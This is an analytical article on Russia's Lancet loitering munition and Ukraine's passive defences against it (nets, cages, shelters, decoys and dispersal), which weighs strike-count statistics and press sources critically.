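# Nets, cages and decoys against Russia's Lancet drone

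## How the Lancet attacks and how its strikes are counted

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead. It can circle while its operator looks for a target, and it destroys itself in the attack. ZALA Aero, an Izhevsk company owned by the arms maker Kalashnikov Concern, first showed it at a Moscow arms fair in June 2019. Russian forces tested it in Syria and have used it in Ukraine since July 2022, mostly against artillery, air defence systems and armoured vehicles.

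Ukrainian troops shoot at Lancets and jam them. They also rely on passive defences, which do nothing to the drone as it approaches. Some are screens, meaning any net, mesh or cage between the drone and its target. Others mislead the attacker: decoys (dummy weapons or vehicles that draw attacks away from real ones), false positions (dummy firing sites with signs of activity, set apart from the real one) and dispersal. Most of the evidence on how well passive defences work comes from the two armies, manufacturers and video that one side chose to publish.

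### The drone and its variants

ZALA presented two models at once. The Lancet-3 weighs up to 12 kg at take-off and carries a payload of up to 3 kg. The smaller Lancet-1 weighs up to 5 kg and carries 1 kg. Safronov (2026), in *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets*, points out that the name now covers a family of drones. Press accounts often omit the version, which probably explains some of the disagreement over specifications. For example, *Lancet*, a 2023 article by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, gives a warhead of up to 5 kg for the newest drones of the time, compared with ZALA's original figure of 3 kg.

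The Lancet's cruising speed is usually given as 80 to 110 km/h, which fits the 100 km/h cited by an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023) gives a top speed of around 300 km/h, which is the speed of the dive. The price is usually given as about $35,000, or 3 million rubles, but Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant, puts it at 3 to 5.5 million rubles.

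The sources disagree about the Lancet's range. RFE/RL gives more than 40 km, and Safronov cites estimates of around 50 km, based on the distances to targets that Lancets have hit. Both figures look too low for at least some of the drones, because in autumn 2023 Lancets struck two Ukrainian combat jets at an airbase near Kryvyi Rih, around 65 km from the nearest Russian-held ground. ZALA (2026) claims distances of more than 100 km in its bulletin of strikes for February, but it won permission to export the drone that same month and so has a strong incentive to advertise its longest strikes.

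The Russian news item *Дальний удар «Ланцета» по европейской IRIS-T оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports the longest claimed strike distance, 196 km, for an attack on a vehicle from an IRIS-T air defence system in the Odesa region. Its source is a Telegram channel, which placed the launch point in the Black Sea, suggested that the drone took off from a boat, and attributed the distance to a radio relay. A relay would keep the operator in contact but would not extend the drone's flight time. At 110 km/h the trip takes about an hour and three quarters. The usual figure for the Lancet-3's endurance is 40 minutes, so either this was a version with far more endurance or the number is wrong.

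The Lancet's disputed range determines how much equipment needs passive protection. A workshop or radar 60 km behind the front can do without a net if the drone's limit is 40 km, but very little in the Ukrainian rear can do without one if the limit is 100 km or more.

### An attack from start to finish

An attack usually begins with an unarmed reconnaissance drone, which can stay up much longer than a Lancet and sends back video of the ground behind the Ukrainian line. The Kyiv Independent names the Orlan-10 and the SuperCam in this role. SPARTANAT's *Lancet in Action* (2025) introduces a film by a journalist embedded with a Russian brigade in the Kursk region. It reports that ZALA's own Z-16 does the same job and that crews use it to tell real targets from decoys. The claim about decoys comes from a reporter who was the unit's guest. Still, the people who watch the video are good at it by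 now. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a substantial body of Russian reconnaissance personnel with long experience of finding small, mobile targets in combat.

Once the crew has a target, a launch team sends the Lancet off a catapult. A target 40 km away is 20 to 30 minutes' flight at cruising speed, which may be long enough for a self-propelled gun to fire and drive off. But the Lancet can loiter, and its operator, who steers by live video from the drone's nose, can look around on arrival. Ukrinform's *Russia uses Lancets to attack priority targets* carries a British Ministry of Defence note that describes a Lancet flying over enemy territory and waiting until someone identifies a target. RFE/RL quotes a Ukrainian artilleryman, interviewed in 2023, who said three Lancets had been reported the day before, flying over and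 "searching for us". The reconnaissance crew, and then the Lancet operator from closer in, can therefore both decide what the drone attacks.

The drone then dives at 300 km/h, covering the last ten metres in about an eighth of a second, which is too fast for a gun crew to respond. Some videos show a box around the target and the Russian words for "target locked". This is consistent with a target lock, software that keeps the drone aimed at an object a person has chosen. ZALA claims much greater capabilities for its newest model.

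The Lancet's own picture ends at impact. Only the reconnaissance drone, if it is still overhead, can film what happened next.

Passive defences act at two stages of this sequence. Decoys, false positions and dispersal influence the choice of target, both when the reconnaissance crew decides which targets are worth a Lancet and when the operator picks the object to dive at. Screens act in the last metres of the dive. Between these stages, defenders rely on guns, jammers and interceptor drones.

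How well a screen protects its target depends partly on the Lancet's warhead. Against armour the drone carries a shaped charge, which focuses its explosion into a narrow jet that can pierce steel. Against people and unarmoured equipment it can carry a charge that scatters fragments instead. The fuze can set off the warhead when the drone hits something, possibly including a net, or at a measured distance before impact. The Kyiv Independent judged in 2023 that a warhead set off by a net was unlikely to do significant damage compared with a direct hit, so a net could be worth having even when it failed to catch the drone intact.

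### Counting strikes from video

Analysts count Lancet strikes from videos that Russian units and Telegram channels post online, because nobody outside the Russian military has a list of launches. Most of the footage comes from reconnaissance drones. For each clip, analysts identify the target and judge whether the Lancet destroyed it, damaged it or missed.

The tally that journalists cite most is LostArmour's. Kulakova, in *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%*, calls it a Russian open-source intelligence site, so the count comes from the side that fires the drones. Two of its running totals, both starting in July 2022, look like this:

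| LostArmour's count | To 3 October 2023 | To 28 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 667 | 1,163 |
| Target destroyed | 210 (31%) | 363 (31%) |
| Target damaged | 355 (53%) | 615 (53%) |
| Missed | 48 (7%) | 92 (8%) |
| Outcome unconfirmed | 52 (8%) | 91 (8%) |

(The outcomes add up to two fewer than the total in both columns.) Nearly half of the strikes were on artillery. On these figures, 84 percent of Lancets hit their target and did some damage, which would be a remarkable record for a $35,000 drone.

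Success rates calculated from published clips can be far too high because many failed strikes are missing from the count. A unit that wants to look good posts its hits and has no reason to post its failures. Many failures would also leave nothing to post. If Ukrainian gunners bring a Lancet down ten kilometres short, the reconnaissance drone above the target films an undisturbed howitzer. Suppose a unit launches 100 Lancets and 30 of them hit. If it publishes every hit and one failure in ten, the public record contains 30 hits and 7 failures, and anyone counting clips will calculate a success rate of 81 percent instead of 30 percent.

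Some of the recorded hits are doubtful too. A flash and smoke seen from a reconnaissance drone may be a warhead exploding against a howitzer or against the cage around it, and a good decoy looks like a real target. Categories can also change when figures are repeated. *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025), a Defensemirror.com news item that draws on unnamed open-source analysts, credits the Lancet with destroying more than 1,070 towed howitzers, 400 infantry fighting vehicles and personnel carriers, 200 radar and communication assets, 80 rocket launchers and 80 air defence systems. That is over 1,800 targets, or about 45 percent of 4,000 uses, not counting tanks or self-propelled guns. LostArmour's share for destroyed targets was 31 percent. The most likely explanation is that damaged targets were relabelled as destroyed at some point.

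The table cannot show whether passive defences worked. Of the 496 strikes that LostArmour added between the two dates, 9 percent were misses, against 7 percent before. A larger rise would be expected if nets and decoys were spreading, but the share could also have stayed nearly steady because the people posting the clips kept to the same habits.

### One unit's hundred launches

Gubarev gave a very different account in a Telegram post, which Safronov reported on 23 October 2026. He wrote that a group in the Russian drone unit Sparta launched about 100 Lancets on one sector of the front over three months from mid-June and hit three targets: a self-propelled gun, an infantry dugout and a kiosk. He estimated that the drones cost 300 to 500 million rubles.

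By his account, Ukrainian air defence stopped most of the rest, and Russian troops destroyed some themselves because their units had not coordinated. He did not mention nets or decoys. He had no complaint about the launch crews or the technical side but blamed the commanders, who he said wasted expensive drones without proper training while reporting success to their superiors.

Gubarev is on the Russian side, and an admission of failure from that side is more credible than a boast. But he was also attacking an officer whom he named and whose photograph he published, so he had a motive to make the numbers look as bad as possible, and the outlet that passed the story on is Ukrainian. His figure also covers only one group on one sector, which may not be typical. It would be a mistake to treat his 3 percent as the Lancet's real success rate in place of LostArmour's 84 percent.

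The account is more useful for showing how the two numbers can both be right. If the group had posted only its three hits, a count of published video would have recorded three successes in three strikes. The account also suggests a limit on how many Lancet failures can be credited to passive defence. A screen only matters for a Lancet that reaches its dive, and if Gubarev is roughly right, very few of this group's did.

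### Interceptor drones and the latest figures

An active defence, the interceptor drone, is the strongest candidate to explain the fall in Lancet strikes. LostArmour recorded 285 strikes in the first 29 days of May 2024, more than in any earlier month. Kulakova, following a report in Forbes, gives 180 for August and 24 for November, which was not yet over. She passes on the explanation that Ukraine had begun sending up large numbers of interceptors, which are adapted FPV (first-person view) drones that a pilot flies by live video. They targeted the ZALA reconnaissance drones that spot for Lancet crews, rather than the Lancets themselves, which left the crews with far fewer targets.

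That explanation is plausible, and the timing fits, but there are reasons for caution. The figure of "up to 90%" for the drop in Russian reconnaissance drones and in their strikes on deep rear targets comes from Serhii Sternenko, who raises money for drones. Ukraine was also stepping up its jamming in the same period. In addition, the reconnaissance drone that finds the target also films the strike, so an interceptor that brings one down removes both the spotter and the camera. The fall in recorded strikes therefore probably overstates the fall in launches, by an unknown amount.

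The fall did not last, if the later totals are comparable. An increase from 1,163 strikes in February 2024 to more than 4,000 uses by November 2025 would mean roughly 135 a month. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Updated Lancet Strike Drone in Ukraine* describes a 2025 version from ZALA with a stronger warhead and a longer operating range. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov attributed the longer range to a new type of antenna. By then, Ukrainian FPV drones were bringing down Lancets as well as their spotter drones.

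The most recent figures on use come from Ukraine's General Staff and cover the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026. Russian forces launched 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones, and Ukrainian units stopped 7,225 of them, or almost 91 percent, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 90% російських «Ланцетів» і «Молній»* (2026). The Molniya, a much cheaper Russian attack drone, very likely makes up most of the total, because the peak of more than 1,600 launches on 30 October was for Molniyas alone. *Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones at Ukraine's front* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports that peak. Without a separate figure for the Lancet, the 91 percent is weak evidence of how often Lancets are stopped. It is also one army's count of its own successes, with the opposite bias to LostArmour's.

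Even identifying a drone as a Lancet is becoming less certain. In October 2026 Beskrestnov reported a new Russian drone at the front with the Lancet's shape and a petrol engine, though he was still waiting for a captured one to examine (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian forces use new drone resembling Lancet at front*, 2026).

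## Nets and cages: how they stop a Lancet and when they fail

Ukrainian crews were hanging nets over tanks by the end of 2022, a few months after the Lancet reached the front. A year later, Kyiv Post wrote that special fencing, or ordinary camouflage netting on a metal frame, seemed to be the most effective defence so far. Against the heavier Lancet-3, however, it ranked jamming and anti-aircraft fire first. Screens are attractive mainly because they are already in place when a Lancet finds a gun and the crew has too little time to move the gun.

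### Three forms of screen

The simplest screen is mesh stretched over a firing position on poles or a frame. Photographs that EurAsian Times described in April 2023 show what look like 152 mm Msta-B howitzers under tall mesh roofs, one with foliage over its barrel. The article quotes a commentator who thought that a gun under a mesh roof among tall trees might have the best protection, but that its crew would struggle to fire it because the trees would block the horizon.

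The steel company Metinvest (2023) announced a factory-made version, the "Lancet catcher", in September 2023. It is a steel frame 10 metres long, 5 metres wide and 5 metres high, covered with chain-link mesh and camouflage, and it weighs about a tonne. A tank or self-propelled gun fits inside. The company says soldiers can put it up without extra equipment and repair it easily after a hit. Metinvest said it could make up to five a week and had donated 32. Those 32 could cover only a small part of Ukraine's artillery.

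The evidence that the catchers work comes from their maker, Metinvest. Its announcement includes a photograph of equipment that a catcher supposedly saved, with no date, place or unit. In Odessa Journal's *How Metinvest produces fake artillery and "lancet catchers"*, the company cites the remains of Lancets tangled in its mesh but gives no specific case.

A cage welded to a vehicle has the advantage of moving with it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use DIY anti-drone armor on their self-propelled guns* describes one on an M109L self-propelled howitzer donated by Italy. Metal grids covered the roof, sides and rear. Crews had already been using folding screens, and Militarnyi presents the welded cage as the next step.

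The third form is a covered shelter, which takes the most work. In April 2024, an AS-90, a British-made self-propelled howitzer, had one more than 3 metres high, roofed with a layer of pine logs. Nets reinforced the shelter and camouflaged it against reconnaissance drones. Militarnyi's *Grid protected the AS-90 from the Russian Lancet* says such a shelter also protects a gun from shells bursting nearby. It also says the first Lancet catchers proved reliable at the front, but its wording is too close to Metinvest's to count as independent confirmation.

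The Ukrainian army was recommending all three forms by March 2023. Taran, Kotlyarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Combined Arms Units to Combat Iranian-Made Strike UAVs "Shahed-136"*, a handbook for commanders that also covers the Lancet, advise units to:

- stretch metal or camouflage nets across the drone's likely line of attack, or use trees, bushes and walls for the same purpose;
- fix metal mesh to vehicles, to disperse the jet from a shaped charge;
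- stack sandbags, logs or tyres around the cabins of stationary equipment such as radars.

They also describe a shelter with an arched metal frame under at least 45 cm of soil. They quote its protection against mortar and artillery shells but give no figure for a Lancet. They consider it practical mainly for permanent bases because of the digging.

It is hard to tell how much of this advice rests on experience with Lancets. Some of it appears in nearly the same words in the handbook's appendix on the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that weighs 200 kg and flies quite differently. Taran and colleagues cite combat experience in general but give no count of screens hit or vehicles saved.

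### What happened when Lancets hit screens

A Lancet that hits a screen may get stuck without exploding. This is the best result for the defender, who keeps the gun and sometimes gains a drone to study. The warhead may also explode at the mesh, some distance from the vehicle. *Sitrep for Nov. 8-10, 2023* (2023), by Conflict Intelligence Team, an independent Russian group of investigators, explains that a grid can protect armour this way because the warhead's jet weakens before reaching it. The attack can still succeed if the drone goes around the screen or the warhead remains effective beyond it.

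The earliest known catch involved a T-72 tank in late 2022. Kyiv Post reports that a camouflage net above the tank stopped two Lancets. EurAsian Times' *'Caught In The Net'* dates a video of this or a very similar incident to December 2022 but mentions only one drone. The net looked like polyester rather than metal, which suggests even a soft net can hold a Lancet.

The most recent catch was in January 2026. *Russian Lancet drone is caught in anti-drone net on Sloviansk front* (Oliynyk, 2026) relays a statement from Ukraine's 11th Army Corps that the Lancet had been attacking passing cars well behind the front when a net stopped it. The corps said nets work "despite widespread scepticism" if troops install them properly. It was defending its own nets, but its photograph, also relayed in the article, shows the drone hanging in one.

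The AS-90 case probably belongs with these catches. Russian forces published a video of a Lancet apparently striking the gun after a fire mission. Khorne Group, a Ukrainian Telegram channel, then released footage of the aftermath. The drone had flown between the shelter's wooden posts, where nets stopped it. Militarnyi does not report whether the warhead exploded. Without the Ukrainian footage, anyone counting strikes from video could reasonably have recorded a hit.

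The clearest account of an early explosion concerns the M109L in July 2023. The makers of its cage published a video of the aftermath and said that a Lancet had dived onto the turret roof, pierced the grid and left only scratches on the armour. Militarnyi attributes the account to the makers, who had an obvious interest in the result.

For two other guns, the sources disagree about whether the warhead went off at all:

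- **Krab, January 2023.** A social media account called Kriegsforscher supplied the photographs of this Polish-made howitzer, with a Lancet stuck in the metal net above it. Militarnyi's *The net saved the AHS Krab self-propelled howitzer* reports that the warhead exploded and that the gun stayed in service. EurAsian Times, looking at the same incident, describes the drone as entangled and disabled.
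- **2S1, March 2023.** The account Ukraine Weapons Tracker posted a photograph of this howitzer near Avdiivka and wrote that the net had apparently caused an early detonation. 19FortyFive, which reproduced the post, noted that the drone was visible on top of a largely undamaged vehicle. Militarnyi's later summary is that the grid held the drone and kept it from hitting the gun.

A partial explosion could explain both photographs, because it would leave enough of the drone to hang in the mesh. Both guns seem to have remained usable.

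Individual cases of screens failing are much harder to find. Militarnyi's article on the Krab says that nets have not saved some howitzers because they did not cover every side a drone could hit. It shows a 2S3 howitzer, seen through a Lancet's camera, with a grid only on its roof, but does not describe the result. EurAsian Times made the same criticism of roof nets in April 2023 and noted that many Lancet hits on Ukrainian artillery were still appearing online. Those hits show that nets had not ended the problem, but many of the guns may not have had nets.

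These six cases cover a little more than three years, during which Lancets made thousands of attacks. They are also as selective as the strike videos, since Ukrainian units have little reason to photograph a burnt-out gun under a net. No source gives how many screened targets Lancets have attacked, so nobody can calculate a success rate for screens.

### Guns that survived without a screen

Lancets have also done little damage to guns they hit directly, so when a screened gun survives, it is harder to tell whether the screen saved it. In late 2022, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade showed a D-20 towed howitzer in the Kherson region that had no screen when a Lancet hit it. Charter97's *Russian Lancet Attacks AFU Howitzer But 'Fails' When Explodes* (2022) reports that the only damage they found was a flat tyre. The warhead may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked normally and hit the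 wrong part of the gun.

RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, concludes that the Lancet's lethality is "often insufficient". One officer said he had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, although it still worked. The article does not say whether the gun had a net or whether all of those drones hit it. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024), a notice about a Forbes article, reports this as "several cases" of hits that failed to damage artillery. The original contains a general judgement and one officer's testimony, which are useful evidence but do not show how many such hits there were.

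Taran and colleagues also questioned whether such a small payload could destroy armoured vehicles. Still, a hit that fails to destroy a gun can put it out of action for a long time. In February 2024 a Lancet hit a Bohdana, a Ukrainian truck-mounted howitzer. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Armour of Ukrainian self-propelled howitzer withstands direct hit by Russian kamikaze drone* (2024), the manufacturer, Ukrainian Armour, said the vehicle's armour had saved the crew. The company presented this as proof of reliability, but the photographs showed a heavily damaged vehicle.

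The M109L is therefore weaker evidence for cages than it looks. The warhead can leave an uncaged D-20 with only a flat tyre, so it might also have done limited harm to an uncaged M109L. A drone caught unexploded in a net is better evidence, because the net visibly kept it off the target.

### Conflicting accounts of the fuze

How often a net can catch a Lancet intact depends on when the fuze sets off the warhead, and published descriptions of this conflict. The oldest is the maker's claim in Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Ministry agrees requirements to Lancet combat drone* (2021), which carries a report from the Russian state agency TASS. The report describes the detonator as "pre-contact", which implies that the warhead explodes before the drone hits anything.

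Taran and colleagues give differing accounts of when a Lancet's warhead explodes. They write in one passage that a Lancet-3's warhead explodes on collision with the target, but their table of specifications lists the fuze as both "non-contact" and "contact". In their advice on protective barriers, they write that the warhead explodes several metres above the target. Different Lancets may have carried different fuzes, or the writers may have combined several sources without reconciling them.

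Kyiv Post reports that metal nets reliably protect artillery against the smaller Lancet-1, which Ukrainian troops sometimes recover unexploded. It says the Lancet-3 is harder to stop because its operator can trigger the warhead after the drone hits the net. The article gives no source for this.

Contact detonation that sometimes failed against a yielding surface best explains the drones found in nets. If every Lancet had exploded before contact, as the 2021 claim implies, nets would have held no intact drones except those with faulty fuzes. It is also doubtful that operators could always detonate the drone themselves. EurAsian Times identifies the drones caught above the T-72 and the Krab as Lancet-3s, the model that supposedly had this feature, and at least the one above the T-72 seems not to have exploded. The operator may have lost the radio link, or only some drones may have had the feature.

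### The Russian response

On 9 November 2023, Russian channels shared a video of a Lancet exploding a few metres short of a Bradley, an American-made infantry fighting vehicle. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new Lancet suicide drone model evades Ukraine's defenses* reports Militarnyi's interpretation that a new version is designed to measure its distance to the target and detonate early. If so, the warhead's jet would cross the remaining gap, and a net there would no longer catch the drone before it exploded or keep the explosion at a safe distance.

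Conflict Intelligence Team also concluded that the early explosion was deliberate, but thought that the warhead had changed. In its view, the new one fires a slug of metal instead of a jet. A slug pierces less armour but keeps its shape over several metres, so a grid does little to weaken it. UAS Vision's *Russian Lancet Drone Explodes Warhead a Few Feet Away* relays an assessment by Forbes that the best-protected vehicles should still withstand it. A towed howitzer would have hardly any armour to protect its crew.

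A second video, of an attack on an M777 howitzer, followed within days. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Nov. 15-17, 2023* (2023) attributes both videos to the same Russian unit, the Black Hussars. None of these accounts mentions a net or cage on either target. The videos are good evidence that Russia had a Lancet that could explode at a distance. The claim that it could defeat screens was an inference from how the warhead seemed to work, though a reasonable one, at least for light nets close to a vehicle.

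Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said the best answer to the new version was to shoot such drones down on approach or jam them, and that destroying the reconnaissance drones that guide them would also help.

Some Ukrainian commanders had been pessimistic even earlier. In an October interview summarised by Conflict Intelligence Team, Andriy Biletsky, commander of the 3rd Assault Brigade, said that nobody had yet developed an efficient way to counter Lancets. He also cited a Russian estimate that up to a third of sorties succeeded, which is far below the 84 percent in LostArmour's video count and far above Gubarev's 3 percent. The estimate is second-hand and does not show how many of the failures were due to nets.

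### Screens after 2023

Ukrainian troops kept building screens against Lancets after distance detonation appeared, which suggests that it had not made screens useless. Militarnyi's *Bohdana ACS received add-on anti-drone screens* reports that Bohdana howitzers received extra screens in 2024, after the damaging hit in February. The nets around the AS-90 stopped a Lancet that April, five months after the first video of the new version.

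The AS-90 case shows that Russian units were still flying Lancets that a net could stop, and the catch near Sloviansk suggests that this remained true in January 2026. The AS-90 case does not show that a net can stop a Lancet that detonates at a distance, because Militarnyi does not identify the version of the drone. Since the drone reached the net, it was probably an older model, or a newer one whose fuze had failed. The value of a net depends more on what share of Lancets can detonate at a distance than on whether such a version exists, but no source reports that share.

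The spread of nets since then is weaker evidence, because most of them are meant to stop other drones. Meduza's *Lines of defense* (2025) describes fishing nets over roads, checkpoints and artillery positions in eastern and southern Ukraine, mainly as protection from FPV drones, which are smaller and far more numerous than Lancets. An army spokesperson said that successful attacks drop "significantly" on netted routes, but gave no figures and did not separate Lancets from other drones.

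Some road nets are meant at least partly to stop Lancets. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) cites Vadym Filashkin, head of the Donetsk regional administration, as saying that nets were going up along highways, including the one between Dobropillia and Lyman, to protect against FPV drones, Lancets and other drones. The institute also reports that Russian forces were using Lancets less often than Molniyas, probably because of the Lancet's price and a shortage of trained operators.

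By autumn 2026 road nets had become government policy. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*, reports a strategy for defensive lines through 2028 and more than 1,000 km of road already under nets. A month later УНН's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026) gave the defence ministry's figure of more than 2,200 km since April 2025. Crews are unlikely to have covered the difference in a month, so the two totals probably measure different things or the lower one was out of date. Neither report says how many Lancets the nets have stopped.

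## Decoys, false positions and dispersal

A decoy has to convince the reconnaissance crew, and then the Lancet operator, that it is worth attacking. A good likeness used to do much to convince them, but Ukrainian troops now also have to imitate the heat, clutter and movement of a real position.

### What the decoys are made of

Metinvest, the steel company behind the Lancet catchers, started making decoys after the army approached it in 2022. The Wall Street Journal visited the workshop in 2023, and Metinvest (2023) published an adapted version of its article. Workers printed pictures of weapons from the internet, made plywood stencils and carved the parts from rigid plastic foam. They used plumbing and scrap for the rest. One decoy mortar, for example, was a sewage pipe on an old satellite dish. A decoy D-20 howitzer took four days to build, an American M777 two weeks and a large air defence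 radar a month.

CNN also went there. Metinvest's *The aim is twofold* (2023), which carries CNN's report, puts the cost of a fake M777 at under $1,000, against several million dollars for a real one. Given the two weeks of work, the lower figure may cover little more than materials.

Volunteers also make decoys. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly*, from March 2024, describes a group in western Ukraine that built fake anti-tank missile launchers from metal, drainage pipes and wood. The first ones cost $78 to $104 each, and later ones about $26. The group sent up to 200 of them to the front. A fake D-20 took them two months to build.

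Inflatable decoys are easier to carry. Inflatech, a Czech company, makes a decoy Leopard 2 tank from synthetic silk that fits in a backpack and inflates in ten minutes. Kyiv Post reports that the company's decoys contain metallic fibres, which imitate the heat and radar signatures of real vehicles, and that small remote-controlled tracked platforms can move them. These selling points come from the manufacturer and do not show how well the decoys work against Russian drones.

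### Heat, tracks and crews

A decoy with only the right shape can pass a quick look from above, but a real gun changes over the course of a day. Its barrel heats up and cools down, its crew comes and goes, and trucks bring shells and leave tracks. ZALA's Z-16 reconnaissance drone can stay up for four hours, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, which is long enough for its operators to notice that none of this is happening. With a thermal camera they may not need to wait, because a howitzer that has supposedly just fired is probably a fake if its barrel is as cold as the ground.

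Metinvest's workers found that they could imitate a hot barrel by setting off inside it the smoke bombs that farmers use against pests. They also added metal to their plywood decoys because plywood alone has the wrong heat signature. More elaborate copies cost more. Kyiv Post cites an estimate of $10,000 for a decoy of the German IRIS-T air defence system with a motorised, revolving "radar".

Tracks are harder to fake, so *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, suggests placing decoys where real equipment has already stood. Troops also have to dig trenches around a decoy and cover it with a camouflage net, as they would for a real gun, but leave enough showing for the enemy to find it. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, reports that Ukrainian crews scatter spent shell casings around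 wooden howitzers and deliberately hang the nets badly.

People working around a decoy are the most convincing sign that it is in use. Alexander and Burlison, two American air defence officers deployed with the mission that assists Ukraine, describe decoys of the Patriot air defence system in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A team stays near the decoy to move its fake radar and launchers. After a strike, people tend to the wreck, which encourages the Russians to believe they hit something real. But this puts people beside an object that is meant to be attacked. Ukrainska Pravda cites a French defence journal's view that, to limit this risk, a decoy should need as few people as possible.

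Alexander and Burlison also argue that a decoy doesn't have to be perfect. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, so a copy made of painted wood and broken parts can pass for the real thing. That is plausible for the reconnaissance crew. The Lancet operator sees the decoy from much closer, but only in the last few seconds of the dive.

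### How many decoys Russian forces have hit

The head of Metinvest's workshop told the Wall Street Journal that the company had supplied 250 decoys and that about half had been struck. Three weeks earlier, a company spokesman had told CNN that "many hundreds" had been destroyed, which is more than the company had supplied. The spokesman may have counted repeated hits on repaired decoys, or he may have exaggerated. He said the company measured its success by the number destroyed, which gave it a reason to prefer a high count.

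The workshop's figure is more credible because it comes with a total, and Ukrainska Pravda also reports that the company announced just over 250 deliveries. The larger number spread more widely, for example in Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*. Metinvest then stopped releasing information, and the General Staff told Ukrainska Pravda the subject was too sensitive to discuss.

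Both figures cover shells, missiles and all types of drone, so neither shows how many Lancets hit the decoys. The workshop did display the remains of one Lancet-3M that had hit a fake radar station.

A decoy that draws artillery fire can also help locate the guns. One platoon commander told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used decoys this way, so that other Ukrainian units could hit the Russian guns. This is less likely to work against a Lancet, because its launch is harder to spot than artillery fire.

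### Decoys that Lancets struck

The best early count comes from Oryx, a website that records equipment losses from photographs and video. By early March 2023, it had listed four Ukrainian decoys hit by Lancets (two towed guns, an Osa air defence vehicle and a launcher from a Buk air defence system). Over the same period, it recorded 154 attacks on real Ukrainian equipment by Lancets and the Kub, an earlier ZALA loitering munition, of which 113 hit and 41 missed. Decoys made up 4 of the 158 recorded attacks, or 2.5 percent.

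The true share was probably higher. A decoy enters the list only if someone watching the video can tell that it is one, so the best fakes may be among the 113 hits. The usual bias against posting failures applies too, although Oryx notes that some Russian units posted strikes on obvious decoys anyway. (The list also has two Russian decoys that Lancets hit, both imitating parts of an S-300 air defence system. Those could have been tests, staged videos or mistakes.)

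Three later cases bring the total to seven:

- The fake radar station at which Metinvest recovered the Lancet-3M wreckage, some time before October 2023.
- A decoy IRIS-T launcher in the Kherson region, hit during Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. 19FortyFive describes a 36-second video of the strike, which the account Ukraine Weapons Tracker released.
- A decoy Su-25 attack aircraft at the Dolgintsevo airbase near Kryvyi Rih, in a video dated 30 November 2023.

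The Wall Street Journal mentions a 2022 video of a Lancet hitting a "radar system" that someone had built from a wrecked vehicle. This may be an eighth case, or it could be one of the air defence vehicles on Oryx's list, since the Osa and the Buk launcher both carry radars.

The Su-25 is the best documented of these. It stood at the base where Lancets had struck two real jets earlier that autumn. The video of the strike had footage from both the Lancet and a drone high above, and Russian channels presented the strike as another success. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* (2023) points out that the aircraft's cockpit was apparently a tarpaulin, its engines hung under the wings like tubes instead of blending into them, and its landing gear looked too flimsy. But it had the right camouflage, blue and yellow wing markings and fake fuel tanks, and it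 stood in a proper blast pen. Most of the mistakes would have been hard to see from high up.

Several well-known decoy strikes should not be counted as Lancet strikes. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a Russian video of "a drone homing in" on an inflatable M270 rocket launcher, but does not name the drone. The documented strike on such a decoy, in the Sumy region in August 2024, was by an Iskander-M ballistic missile. Kyiv Post and Army Recognition's *Czech-made M270 MLRS inflatable decoy from Inflatech tricks Russian strike forces* (2024) both report this, but rely on the same Czech blogger. Forces News may have been describing another attack, or the drone may only have been filming, but neither possibility is good evidence of a Lancet strike.

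United24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* attributes a January 2026 strike on a fake F-16 to a BM-35, a different loitering munition from the Lancet. The most famous decoys of the war, wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher, drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in 2022. Each missile cost $1 million or more, so Russia wasted far more money per hit than it does when a decoy draws a Lancet.

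### What a $1,000 decoy is worth

A $35,000 Lancet costs at least 35 times as much as a decoy priced under $1,000. But how much Ukraine gains when a decoy draws a Lancet depends on what the drone would have done otherwise.

Suppose a Russian crew has found one real howitzer and three decoys and cannot tell them apart. It launches one Lancet, which always hits the target the operator chooses. The Lancet has a one in four chance of hitting the howitzer, whereas without the decoys it would be certain to hit it. The strike costs Russia $35,000 in both cases, so the benefit to Ukraine is the much better chance of keeping a howitzer worth far more.

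The benefit shrinks quickly if the crew can identify some of the decoys. Ruling out one decoy raises the chance of hitting the gun to one in three, and ruling out two raises it to one in two. If the crew rules out all three, the decoys give the gun no protection.

It also shrinks if the crew has more Lancets. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* reports that in 2024 Russian crews typically launched loitering munitions one after another until one hit. If the crew attacks each of the four objects no more than once, it needs 2.5 Lancets on average to hit the howitzer. The decoys then cost Russia an extra 1.5 drones, or about $52,500, but Ukraine still loses the howitzer unless the gunners use the extra time to move it. They may not have long. In May 2024, a Ukrainian artillery officer described a third Lancet arriving ten minutes after the second.

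Sometimes a decoy draws a Lancet that the Russians would not otherwise have fired, because they had not found the real gun. The decoy then saves nothing that day, and it helps Ukraine only if the drone would have hit something real later. This was becoming less certain as Lancets became more plentiful. LostArmour recorded just over 1,800 uses in 2024, compared with 898 in the previous two years combined.

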